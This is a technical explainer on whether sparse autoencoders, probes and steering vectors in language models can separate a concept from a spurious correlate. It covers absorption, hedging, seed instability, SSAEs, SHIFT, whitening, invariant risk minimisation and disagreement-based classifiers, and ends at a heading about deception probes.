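Let a and b again be the directions for formality and length, but let each feature now be either present (1) or absent (0). A long informal text has the activation b, which an SAE with the directions a and b rebuilds using one latent with the value 1. Rotated directions (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2 also rebuild it perfectly, but they need two latents of 0.71 each, a total of 1.41. The reconstruction error is zero either way, so only the penalty distinguishes the two solutions. (To rebuild a short formal text, the rotated SAE would need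 a further latent for a − b, since latents can't be negative.)

For a text that is both formal and long, the comparison reverses. The original directions use two latents with a total activation of 2, and the rotated ones use one latent with an activation of 1.41. If a share q of the texts have both features and the rest have exactly one, the original directions use an average of 1 + q latents per text and the rotated ones use 2 − q. The rotated solution is sparser when more than half of the texts have both features, and its L1 penalty is lower when q is above about 41%.

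### When sparse recovery is unique

Mathematicians studied this problem as dictionary learning before SAEs existed. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, consider activations that each combine at most k of m directions. They assume the spark condition, which requires that two different combinations of at most k directions never produce the same activation. Under this condition, and given enough varied examples, any set of m directions that reconstructs the data using at most k at a time must be the original set, up to order and scale.

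A corollary is that, when k is smaller than the number of dimensions, the only matrices that satisfy the spark condition and keep every k-sparse vector k-sparse are those that reorder and rescale the coordinates. A rotation that mixes coordinates may therefore make some vectors sparser, but it makes others less sparse.

In one version of the theorem, k + 1 random examples from every possible set of k features are enough to guarantee the result. With 32,768 features and 32 active at a time, there are more than 10¹⁰⁰ such sets, so no training corpus can cover a meaningful fraction of them. Having this many examples is sufficient for the result but not necessary.

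*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that far fewer sets are enough, although its theorem still requires a great many examples of each. The theorem also allows for noise, with an error in the recovered directions at most proportional to the noise. Its main requirement on the sets is that, for every feature, the sets containing it have no other feature in common. For example, if 16 features are arranged in a 4 × 4 grid, and each row and each column is a set of features that can occur together, these eight sets are enough because each feature's row and column share only that feature.

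The requirement fails if long texts are always formal, because every set containing length also contains formality. Uniqueness fails too. Replacing b with b + ca, for any number c, and adjusting the coefficient of a to compensate gives the same data with no more directions than before, as long as coefficients may be negative. The length direction can therefore contain any amount of the formality direction, which itself stays fixed.

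More recent theorems for SAEs have similar conditions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) requires that each data point contain few features and that the features be nearly perpendicular, but it doesn't require the number of features to be known. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the solution is unique in the limit of extreme sparsity, given as many latents as features and a condition on how the features overlap. In that limit an activation almost never contains more than one feature, so the theorem assumes away the problem of features that occur together.

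Even where the best solution is unique, an SAE might not find it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that researchers don't know whether the directions SAEs learn satisfy such conditions. It also argues that the usual encoder, one matrix followed by a simple nonlinearity, is too limited to compute the sparsest combination.

### Why merging can be cheaper

The case in which long texts are always formal shows what the L1 penalty does in practice. This table gives the sum of the latents needed to rebuild each kind of text exactly, first with separate directions and then with b replaced by a merged direction:

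| Text | a and b | a and (a + b)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal and short | 1 | 1 |
| Formal and long | 2 | 1.41 |
| Informal and long | 1 | impossible |

If every long text is formal, a sparse autoencoder that merges length and formality into one latent reconstructs its inputs perfectly with a lower sparsity penalty. The separate formality latent then doesn't activate on long texts, because the merged latent covers them. Researchers call this feature absorption. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a latent for US cities that doesn't activate on New York or Detroit, which have their own latents.

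The merged version is worse when some long texts are informal, because rebuilding b from it would require a negative amount of a. This helps explain why correlation alone need not cause merging. In a simulation by Chanin and colleagues, one feature occurred in 20% of the examples that had a second feature and in 10% of those that didn't. An SAE with two latents found both features correctly.

A spare latent changes the result again, because the SAE can then use all three directions a, b and (a + b)/√2. The merged latent lowers the loss on every text that has both features, and the separate latents represent the texts that have only one. Chanin and colleagues cite earlier work on this problem, in which an SAE might learn a "red triangle" latent in addition to "red" and "triangle".

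### SAEs with too few latents

Chanin and colleagues focus on a different kind of merging, which they call feature hedging. It comes from the reconstruction error instead of the penalty, and it happens when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features.

Suppose an SAE has only one latent. The activation is a in 30% of examples, a + b in 10%, and zero in the rest. If the SAE uses the same unit vector d to encode and decode, with no bias terms, its squared error on an activation h is ‖h‖² − (d·h)². The best d therefore maximises the average of (d·h)², which makes it proportional to a + 0.30b. The average error is 0.100 when d = a and 0.070 with this mixture. Swapping the two percentages changes the best direction to a + 0.85b.

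The latent captures a little of b whenever b occurs, but it slightly misrepresents a when a occurs alone. This lowers the overall error because squared error penalizes one large mistake more than several small ones. A stronger L1 penalty hardly helps, since the mixed latent is active on exactly the same examples as the pure one.

Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent SAEs on two features and varied how the features occurred together. When the features were independent, the latent represented only one of them. When the second occurred only with the first, the latent mixed them. When they were positively correlated but each also occurred alone, the latent mixed them only if the sparsity penalty was weak. When they were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative component of the second feature, regardless of the penalty.

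To look for hedging in a language model, they trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. They then added 64 latents to each SAE and continued training it, alongside an unextended copy, on the same text. If an old latent had been hedging, adding a latent for the missing feature should reduce that feature's component in the old latent. They measured how far the old latents' directions had shifted along the new ones, and subtracted the shift along 64 random directions.

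The shift was by far the largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above the random baseline at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested. In one case, the single added latent responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

The trend with size supports their explanation, but random directions are probably too low a baseline. Unlike random directions, SAE directions tend to lie where activations vary, so old latents might shift more along the new directions for that reason alone. The latents of an unrelated SAE trained on the same model would be a stricter comparison.

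Making the SAE wider reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring the first few latents to rebuild the activation on their own. This effectively puts a narrow SAE inside a wide one, which brings hedging back. Chanin and colleagues adjusted the weight given to these inner SAEs, and an intermediate setting did best on several tests. However, larger weights did better on a test of removing spurious concepts, and the researchers can't fully explain why.

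### Same data, different seeds

If the SAE objective had one easily found solution, training twice would give the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

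They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings matched it to the same latent and both similarities were at least 0.7. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

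Across nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in no other SAE. Some of these had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its nearest counterpart in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Overlap fell as the SAEs grew and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller L1 SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement. Paulo and Belrose also learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed, so agreement between them may overstate how reproducible they are.

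Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the objective's many local optima. This non-uniqueness is weaker than that of an equivalence class of exact solutions, because one SAE might be slightly better than the other, and a perfect optimiser might always find the same one. But the practical problem is much the same for someone who uses the SAE that training produced.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, which estimates, across several models and types of SAE, how likely each latent is to reappear when the SAE is retrained with a new seed. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and preserve the model's predictions. Individual unstable latents had little effect and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or wording.

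They also found that unstable latents can reflect real features. In their synthetic data, some true features occupied several dimensions. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the same subspace, and therefore the same information, and differed only in the axes along which their latents divided it.

Agreement between seeds doesn't show that a latent represents a single concept, either. If hedging makes a + 0.3b the best direction, training should find it from every seed. The threshold of 0.7 is also low enough to match a with the equal mixture a + b, since their cosine similarity is 0.71. In practice most pairs were either very similar or very different, so few latents are likely to have counted as matches this way.

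### Learning from differences between texts

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, try to restore uniqueness by changing the data. A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) subtracts one text's activation from another's and reconstructs the difference from a few latents. No one has to label which concepts changed. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in three concepts and share two. Subtraction removes what the texts share, so the SSAE only has to represent the changes.

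Their theorem states that the SSAE recovers the true changes up to order and scale. It rests on these assumptions:

- Activations are a linear function of the concepts.
- The directions of the concepts that change within pairs are linearly independent. There can therefore be no more such concepts than the activation has entries.
- Taken together, the changes span all of these concepts.
- For each concept, every other concept changes in at least one kind of pair in which the first stays fixed.
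- The sizes of the changes follow a continuous distribution.

The SSAE must also have as many latents as there are changing concepts, and its limit on active latents must equal the true average number of changes.

In the proof, perfect reconstruction determines the solution up to an unknown invertible matrix. Any matrix that mixes concepts would raise the average number of nonzero entries in the changes above the limit, so the matrix can only reorder and rescale the concepts.

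The fourth assumption can hold even if formality and length are strongly correlated across individual texts, as long as formality changes without length in some pairs and length changes without formality in others. It fails if the two always change together.

The fifth assumption matters when concepts are correlated. Suppose formality and length each take only the values −1 and +1, and agree in 95% of texts. Between two texts drawn at random, an average of one concept changes, because each changes half the time. The same texts can also be described by the sum and difference of the two values, each of which mixes the two concepts. When both concepts change in the same direction, which is by far the most common change, only the sum changes. The average number of changes falls to 0.64, so the mixed description is sparser and satisfies the limit.

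When the sizes of changes vary continuously, two simultaneous changes almost never cancel exactly, so the mixed description needs two entries for them and loses its advantage. But the theorem doesn't fully cover SSAE training in practice, which replaces the count of nonzero entries with an L1 penalty. That penalty can still favour the mixture if the two changes are usually of similar size.

Joshi and colleagues tested SSAEs with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between each concept's label and the latent most correlated with it, averaged over concepts. A perfect score is 1. On Gemma-2-2B activations for a dataset with two correlated concepts, the SSAE scored 0.90, compared with 0.50 to 0.58 for ordinary SAEs and 0.77 for a linear probe. Latents that mix concepts could explain the low scores, since the sum of two independent, equally strong concepts has a correlation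 of 0.71 with each.

In that dataset, at most one concept changes within any pair, so the SSAE works from single-concept changes. This is much easier than separating the concepts from individual texts. The SSAE's advantage over ordinary SAEs was smaller on other datasets. It scored 0.76 on questions about truthfulness, compared with 0.74 for the public Gemma Scope SAE, and 0.62 compared with 0.61 on refusals. The probe did better than the SSAE on all four real datasets, although only narrowly on truthfulness. Joshi and colleagues don't claim that SSAEs are always better.

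They suggest pairing prompts at random in practice. This makes each concept more likely to change without the others, but random texts may differ in more ways than an activation has entries, which would violate the second assumption.

Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, obtain a similar guarantee from the model's behaviour. They group inputs by the model's response and assume that, for every concept, two groups differ only in that concept. This assumption about pairs of behaviours replaces the one about pairs of texts, but it is also hard to check when the true concepts are unknown.

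### Four concepts with a controlled correlation

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on text whose concepts they controlled. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, such as "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings." Each sentence has four labels: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (science, news, fantasy or other). They varied how often positive sentiment and the science domain occurred together in the training data, using correlation settings from 0 to 1. The concepts remained independent in the test data.

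Mueller and colleagues ran the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, trained probes and four types of SAE on the activations, and measured the MCC. Probes scored highest at correlations up to 0.9, well above most SAEs, but their scores held steady only up to about 0.5 and then declined. SSAEs were among the best unsupervised methods, and their scores stayed flat up to a correlation of 1.0. Mueller and colleagues conclude that with the right type of SAE, a correlation may not matter unless it is nearly complete.

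They also found that most latents predicted only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. As a probe was given more latents, its accuracy generally levelled off at about ten. The best single latent may therefore be a poor summary of what the SAE has learned about a concept.

The flat SSAE curve is mostly compatible with a footnote in the same paper that seems to contradict it. According to the footnote, no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, but a couple of examples in which they vary separately could be enough. The data that Mueller and colleagues generated include such examples even at the strongest setting. Every science sentence is positive, but sentiment remains evenly distributed in the other domains, so there are still positive, neutral and negative news stories.

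The two concepts are therefore not completely correlated in the footnote's sense. If the four domains are equally common, half of all sentences are positive, and the ordinary correlation between the labels "science" and "positive" is only about 0.58. The exact figure may differ because the researchers also selected examples to match the target correlation as closely as possible.

The SSAE receives random pairs of these sentences. Some pairs differ only in sentiment, such as a neutral and a positive news story, and others differ only in domain, such as a positive fantasy sentence and a positive science sentence, so the fourth assumption of the SSAE theorem still holds at a setting of 1.0. If every positive sentence were also about science, and the other domains had no sentiment of their own, these pairs would not exist and the footnote would apply.

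The theorem doesn't fully explain the result, because the concepts are categories and changes in them may not vary continuously in size. A flat curve also doesn't prove that the latents separate the concepts. In examples of generated text, steering with SAEs trained at the strongest setting tended to change several concepts at once.

### Steering one latent, moving several concepts

Mueller and colleagues then tested whether the latents could control the concepts separately. For each value of a concept, they took the latent most correlated with it and set it to five times its highest value in training. Probes at the model's last layer measured how much each concept changed. They define selectivity as the effect on the target divided by the sum of the effects on all values of the other three concepts. The averages were:

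| SAE type | Pythia, correlation 0.1 | Pythia, correlation 0.9 | Gemma, correlation 0.1 | Gemma, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

At a selectivity of 0.29, the side effects add up to about 3.4 times the intended effect. They are spread over seven to nine values, so each moves a little under half as much as the target on average. Some individual latents were much more selective, reaching 1.29.

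The correlation in the training data does little to explain the side effects of steering. Selectivity rose in four of the six comparisons when the correlation went from 0.1 to 0.9. Side effects were already common when the concepts were almost independent, so they are not good evidence that the SAEs had absorbed a spurious correlate. Steering strength may be partly responsible, because five times the highest training value is far outside the model's normal operating range, and weaker steering might be more selective.

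Mueller and colleagues also steered two latents at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every case they report. So two latents can avoid interfering with each other even when each changes several concepts. The test provides little information about SSAEs, however, because they were trained on the last layer, where the linear probes used for measurement also operate, and the effects of adding vectors to a linear probe's input always add up.

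Comparing the SAE types is also harder because the others used a middle layer. The paper acknowledges this and reports that those SAEs did worse on the last layer in pilot experiments. Choosing latents by their estimated effect on the output, instead of their correlation with the concept, gave slightly lower selectivity.

### Removing features by judgement

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks, Can Rager and colleagues introduced SHIFT, a method that uses SAE latents when the labelled data cannot separate two concepts. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label as well as profession did.

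On biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, the classifier got the profession right in about 62% of cases. It labeled men as professors and women as nurses in about 87% of cases. For male nurses and female professors, it was right only about a quarter of the time.

SHIFT first finds the SAE latents that contribute most to the classifier's output. A person then looks at the texts that activate each latent and decides whether it is relevant to the task. In this experiment, the researchers judged 55 of the 67 latents irrelevant, including some that responded to female pronouns and names. They set those latents to zero whenever the classifier ran. Accuracy on profession rose to about 88%, and agreement with gender fell to 54%, close to chance. When they also retrained the classifier on the edited activations, using the same one-sided training set, accuracy reached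 93%, equal to that of a classifier trained on balanced data.

The biographies alone could not have produced this improvement, because a gender classifier and a profession classifier fit them equally well. Part of the missing information came from the SAE, which could represent gender and profession separately because it had learned its latents from a large general corpus, in which women are not always nurses. The rest came from the person, who decided that the classifier should use profession. Someone who wanted to detect gender could have kept the other latents.

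SHIFT depends on the SAE having separated the two concepts. If one latent responds to "female nurse", keeping it retains some information about gender, and removing it discards some about profession. Absorption and hedging both produce such latents. The person also has to recognise which latents represent the correlate, which is easy for a latent that responds to pronouns and much harder for one whose examples have no obvious theme.

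## Separating stable from spurious by varying the data

SHIFT needed a person to recognise the correlate among an SAE's latents. A researcher who already knows the correlate can often remove its correlation with the concept from the data before fitting anything. If nobody knows the correlate, comparing datasets may reveal it, provided its relation to the concept differs between them.

### When the correlate is known

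A balanced dataset for the formality probe has equal numbers of long formal, short formal, long informal and short informal texts. Length then no longer predicts formality, so ρ = 0 and the difference of means is 2a.

Balancing discards data. If length matches formality in 900 of 1,000 texts, only 100 texts break the pattern, so a balanced subset has only about 200 texts. Giving the rare texts more weight uses all 1,000, but the estimate still depends heavily on the same 100. It's also hard to balance many correlates at once, since a yes-or-no concept and ten yes-or-no correlates have 2,048 possible combinations.

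If a matched pair of texts differs only in the concept, subtracting one text's activations from the other's cancels everything they share, including features nobody has thought to list. But changing only the concept is hard. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* uses prompts that ask for "a professional and formal message" or "a casual and informal message" about the same topic. The topic cancels, but "professional" always appears with "formal", so the resulting vector may partly represent business correspondence.

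Tan and colleagues balanced their data, but their steering vectors still favoured one answer letter in some datasets, so researchers should also test on cases where the concept and the correlate disagree. In the two-feature model, the difference of means was 96.0% accurate overall but only 62.3% accurate on these cases. Many papers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across all combinations of concept and correlate. The test set needs enough examples of the rare combinations, because an accuracy of 62% measured on 50 texts has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

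### Control tasks

Control tasks address a different worry, that a probe might learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that label each word with its part of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly gave each distinct word one of the 45 labels, which it kept wherever it occurred. A probe can only learn these labels by memorising the one assigned to each word.

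Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task's random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's slightly higher accuracy may therefore reflect its greater capacity to memorise. The first layer gave slightly better accuracy than the second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points lower.

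*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions what the control measures, arguing that random labels produce a task unlike natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best model for the control task memorises each word's label and guesses the most frequent label for new words.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. By this measure, it was the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. A possible explanation given in the paper is that the activations already contain what the control task needs. If they identify each word clearly, they are partly responsible for a high control score.

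None of this detects a spurious correlate, because randomising the labels breaks their link with the correlate as well as with the concept. Suppose a formality probe uses only the length coordinate. With ρ = 0.8 and a noise variance of 0.25, it classifies about 88% of texts correctly. If we give each text a random label, no probe can exceed 50% on new texts, so the probe's selectivity is 38 points, all of it due to length.

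High selectivity shows that the activations contain something that predicts the labels, but this may be only a correlate of the target property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that the representation encodes the property itself, which the length probe shows is too strong.

Memorisation is a smaller concern for the difference of means. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) computes directions from one set of contrasting examples and applies them to another without further training, so the probe's capacity doesn't need controlling. It compares the results with those from random labels and random directions. Random directions wouldn't expose length either, since they rarely point along it. A more useful control is to hold formality fixed, vary the length, and see whether the score changes.

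### Rescaling within one dataset

If the correlate is unknown, a researcher can still remove any advantage it gets from its scale. A probe that keeps its weights small favours features with a large scale, as in the earlier example, where storing length as 3l instead of l made the probe rely on it almost entirely. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) remove this advantage by whitening the activations, which rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated. Whitening requires no labels for the correlate.

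In one simulation, the spurious feature was five times as large as the real one and matched the label in 90% of 1,000 training examples. On test data without the correlation, a probe fitted after whitening was almost perfectly accurate when there were fewer noise features than examples. When there were more noise features than examples, it was less accurate but still much better than an ordinary probe. Holstege and colleagues also report improvements on standard benchmarks.

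However, their theorem shows that some weight remains on the spurious feature. When we account for the features' scales, its weight relative to the real feature is

ρσ² / (σ² + 1 − ρ²),

which is exactly the linear discriminant's k from the two-feature model. With the simulation's low noise, σ² = 0.01, this is only about 0.02. With σ² = 0.25 it is again 0.33.

Whitening doesn't help if the correlation is complete. When every formal text is long and length is stored as 3l, the texts lie at (1, 3) and (−1, −3). They vary along a single line, so rescaling them can't change the relative weights, which remain 0.1 and 0.3.

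### What two environments reveal

A second dataset with a different correlation provides new information. Suppose that length follows formality with ρ = 0.8 in one collection and ρ = −0.2 in another. The differences of means are

2(a + 0.8b) and 2(a − 0.2b).

Subtracting one from the other gives 2b. The concept cancels and only the correlate remains, although nobody labelled the texts by length.

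Finding b doesn't tell us what a is. Suppose the concept's direction were instead a′ = a + 0.3b, and the correlations were 0.5 and −0.5. The differences of means would then be 2(a′ + 0.5b) and 2(a′ − 0.5b), which are the same two vectors as before. The means therefore tell us only that the concept's direction lies on the line a + tb, where t can be any number. Knowing the correlation in either collection would determine the direction, but that requires labels for length.

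A probe doesn't need a, because it can use the part of the direction perpendicular to b, which is the same for every point on the line. If a and b are perpendicular, this part is a itself, and the probe's accuracy is 97.7% in every environment. If their cosine similarity is 0.5, this part is a − 0.5b, which is unaffected by the correlate but captures less of the concept. The signal-to-noise ratio falls to 0.87 times its value in the perpendicular case, and the accuracy is 95.8%, again in every environment.

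This gives a clean probe but not necessarily a clean steering vector, since adding a − 0.5b would also lower the correlate.

*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this calculation. Its method, ISR-Mean, averages the positive examples in each environment and finds the directions along which these averages differ. It treats those directions as spurious and trains a classifier on the rest of the space. The theorem allows any invertible linear mixing of the features, so they needn't be perpendicular.

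If the spurious features occupy d dimensions, ISR-Mean needs at least d + 1 environments, because d + 1 averages have only d independent differences. A second method, ISR-Cov, also uses the covariances and needs just two environments if the variance of the spurious features differs between them. A later extension, *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023), uses the averages of several classes, so with k classes about d/k + 1 environments are enough. When Wang and colleagues applied their methods to the hidden activations of trained networks, ISR-Mean consistently raised worst-group accuracy on two image datasets and one text dataset.

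These theorems assume unlimited data, and the calculation is sensitive to sampling error. If activations have 4,096 entries, each with a noise variance of 0.25, and each collection has 1,000 formal and 1,000 informal texts, the estimate of b has a cosine similarity of only about 0.70 with the true direction. If the correlations were 0.8 and 0.7 instead of 0.8 and −0.2, the same precision would require about 100,000 texts of each kind in each collection. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so fewer texts may be enough in practice.

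The calculation also works only if the concept itself doesn't change between environments. Suppose formality is 50% more pronounced in the second collection, so that its difference of means is 2(1.5a − 0.2b). Subtracting now gives −a + 2b instead of 2b, and the perpendicular direction is a + 0.5b. A probe along this direction still uses length, and it classifies only about 81% of the mismatched texts in the first collection correctly. Features whose correlation with the concept is the same in both collections also remain, because subtracting cancels them along with the concept.

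### Invariant risk minimisation

ISR looks for features whose averages change between environments. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead looks for a predictor that needs no adjustment from one environment to the next. Arjovsky and colleagues search for a representation and a classifier that minimise the total loss, subject to the classifier being optimal in every environment. This is difficult to optimise directly, so the practical version, IRMv1, minimises

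Σ [ R(Φ) + λ (dR(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

The sum runs over environments, Φ is the predictor, R is its average loss in each environment, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The derivative is zero if multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the loss.

With squared error, the best prediction of formality from length alone is 0.8c in the first collection and −0.2c in the second. No single multiple of c is optimal in both, so a predictor based on length incurs a penalty. The best prediction from the coordinate h·a is 0.8(h·a) in both collections, so it incurs no penalty.

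IRM needs environments whose spurious correlations differ. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that two random halves of one dataset have the same correlations, and that the usual practice of shuffling data from different sources destroys the information the method needs. Splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations. For text classification, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* creates environments by deliberately varying the strength of the spurious correlations. This is a reasonable way to test IRM, but someone who can control a spurious feature this way could also balance it across labels.

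Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) examine the method in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* with a very small example. It is based on a task by Arjovsky and colleagues in which the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label. The label Y, the digit X₁ and the colour X₂ are each either −1 or +1.

In one example, the digit matches the label in 75% of cases in both training environments, while the colour matches it in 90% of cases in one environment and 80% in the other. Ordinary training produces a model that predicts from the colour, so when the colour matches the label in only 10% of cases, the model is wrong in 90% of them. The practical version of IRM finds the predictor that uses only the digit.

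Next, let the digit match in 90% of cases and the colour in 80% and 75%. Practical IRM now does worse than ordinary training when the colour correlation reverses. These are the losses (half the mean squared error):

| Method | Training, colour matches 80% | Training, colour matches 75% | Test, colour matches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, exact form | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
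| IRM, practical form | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The penalty doesn't prevent this. The practical method's predictor is approximately f = 0.625X₁ + 0.331X₂. For squared error, the derivative in the penalty is zero when the average of f² equals the average of fY. If m is the correlation between colour and label, both averages equal 0.5 + 0.331m, whatever m is. The predictor therefore has no penalty in any environment, even though it uses colour, so adding environments would not help. The exact form of IRM rejects this predictor because its condition covers every function of f, including ones that treat f's four possible values separately.

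All three predictors in the table give the same yes-or-no answers and differ only in confidence. The example proves that the practical penalty can favour a spurious feature, but accuracy doesn't suffer here.

Kamath and colleagues also find that IRM is very sensitive to sampling. A predictor that is invariant in the full population usually has a slightly different optimal scale in each finite sample, so IRM slightly penalizes it too.

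*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that the number of environments matters even with unlimited data. In the paper's linear model, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more environments than spurious dimensions. Otherwise it relies on spurious features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower training loss than the best invariant one.

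Their nonlinear result is more discouraging. They construct a predictor that behaves almost exactly like the ideal one on the training environments and nearly minimises the penalised loss. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like an ordinary predictor on almost every example, and its accuracy is close to zero if the spurious correlations reverse. The theorem proves that such predictors exist but doesn't show that training usually finds them. The linear result is more relevant to linear probes on frozen activations.

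Several later methods replace IRM's condition with a stricter one; one of them penalises differences in loss between environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that their negative results extend to these methods. Penalising differences in loss can also rule out a good predictor. In the earlier example where X₁ causes Y, the noise variance of Y was 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. These variances are the mean squared errors of predicting Y from X₁, so the method would penalise the correct predictor.

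### Classifiers that disagree

Environment methods need labelled data in which the correlation varies. If length and formality always agree in the labelled texts, researchers can instead train several classifiers and choose between them afterwards.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train a network with two or more outputs, called heads, on labelled data and a separate set of unlabelled examples in which the features don't always agree. Each head must predict the known labels correctly, and the heads' predictions on the unlabelled examples should be as close to statistically independent as possible. Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't work, because one head could give the opposite answer to another while relying on the same feature.

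In the formality example, one head should end up using formality and the other length. The heads agree on every labelled text but disagree on a short formal one. Labelling that text as formal selects the first head. In general, the method picks the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most, a person labels them, and the method keeps the head that got the most right.

Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of water birds and land birds, after removing all the training images in which the background didn't match the bird. With two heads, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two separately trained models. With four labels from the new data, it outperformed two methods that used 128 labels, one of which retrains only the last layer on a balanced set of new examples.

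The results were less consistent when the training correlation was incomplete. When the researchers tuned both methods using labels for the correlate, this method's worst-group accuracy on photographs of celebrities was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for an alternative. The alternative scored only 40.6% when they tuned it on average accuracy.

The method fails if length and formality always agree in the unlabelled data too, because a head that uses length and a head that uses formality will then make the same predictions. It also needs someone to label the difficult cases correctly, which is easy for a bird on the wrong background but may be much harder for a model's reply that is deceptive in one respect and honest in another. If several unknown features correlate with the label, both heads may rely on spurious ones.

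### Agreement across seeds and layers

An ordinary ensemble doesn't offer the same choice. In a smaller experiment with three features that all predicted the label, Lee and colleagues found that independently trained models each used roughly the same mixture of all three. The models learned similar solutions because they shared training data and a bias toward simple solutions. Someone who saw only this similarity might mistake the mixture for the true concept.

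Repeated runs of a probe can also agree because the correlate is present in the data for all of them. But the difference-of-means vectors from the collections with ρ = 0.8 and ρ = −0.2 have a cosine similarity of only 0.64, because the correlation differs between the two collections.

Agreement between layers has the same weakness. If formal texts also tend to be long, a probe for formality can pick up length at every layer that represents it. The layers process the same texts, so they do not provide independent evidence about which of the two features defines the concept.

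### Four proposed conditions

The first version of Venkatesh and Kurapath's paper, *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, proposes four conditions, any one of which should make a steering vector identifiable. Its experiments test a consequence of non-identifiability but not whether these conditions restore uniqueness, so we have to judge the conditions by their assumptions.

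The first condition is that the traits are independent, which would let ICA recover their directions. But a spurious correlate is by definition not independent of the concept in the current data, so the condition fails unless the researcher finds data in which the two are independent.

The paper's sparsity condition requires the true steering vector to have few nonzero entries, and the researcher to observe its effect on many outputs. Different sparse vectors must also have clearly distinguishable effects on those outputs. Otherwise, equally sparse vectors could fit the same observations. For example, if the only output is 3f + l, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 3) each have one nonzero entry and the same effect. An L1 penalty would favor (1, 0), but only because the output responds more strongly to f. Sparsity also depends on the coordinates, since rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives both vectors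 two nonzero entries.

The paper also proposes observing the same trait in several environments where the spurious correlations change but the true signal doesn't. Of the four conditions, this one addresses contamination most directly. The two-environment calculation shows that it can work for probes. However, the differences of means alone determine the concept's direction only up to an unknown amount of b.

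The remaining condition, consistency across layers, is that the steering vector at one layer is approximately a known matrix W times the vector at the previous layer. Suppose W turns the pure vector a into a₂ and the correlate b into b₂. It then turns the mixed vector a + 0.8b into a₂ + 0.8b₂, so both the pure and mixed sequences satisfy the condition exactly. Consistency may reduce random errors when a researcher estimates each layer separately, but it can't remove a correlate that passes through the same layers as the concept.

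The paper concludes that these conditions clarify which assumptions are "necessary" to restore identifiability, but the proposition states only that they are sufficient. Other information, such as labels for the correlate, might also work.

### Choosing directions for a deception probe

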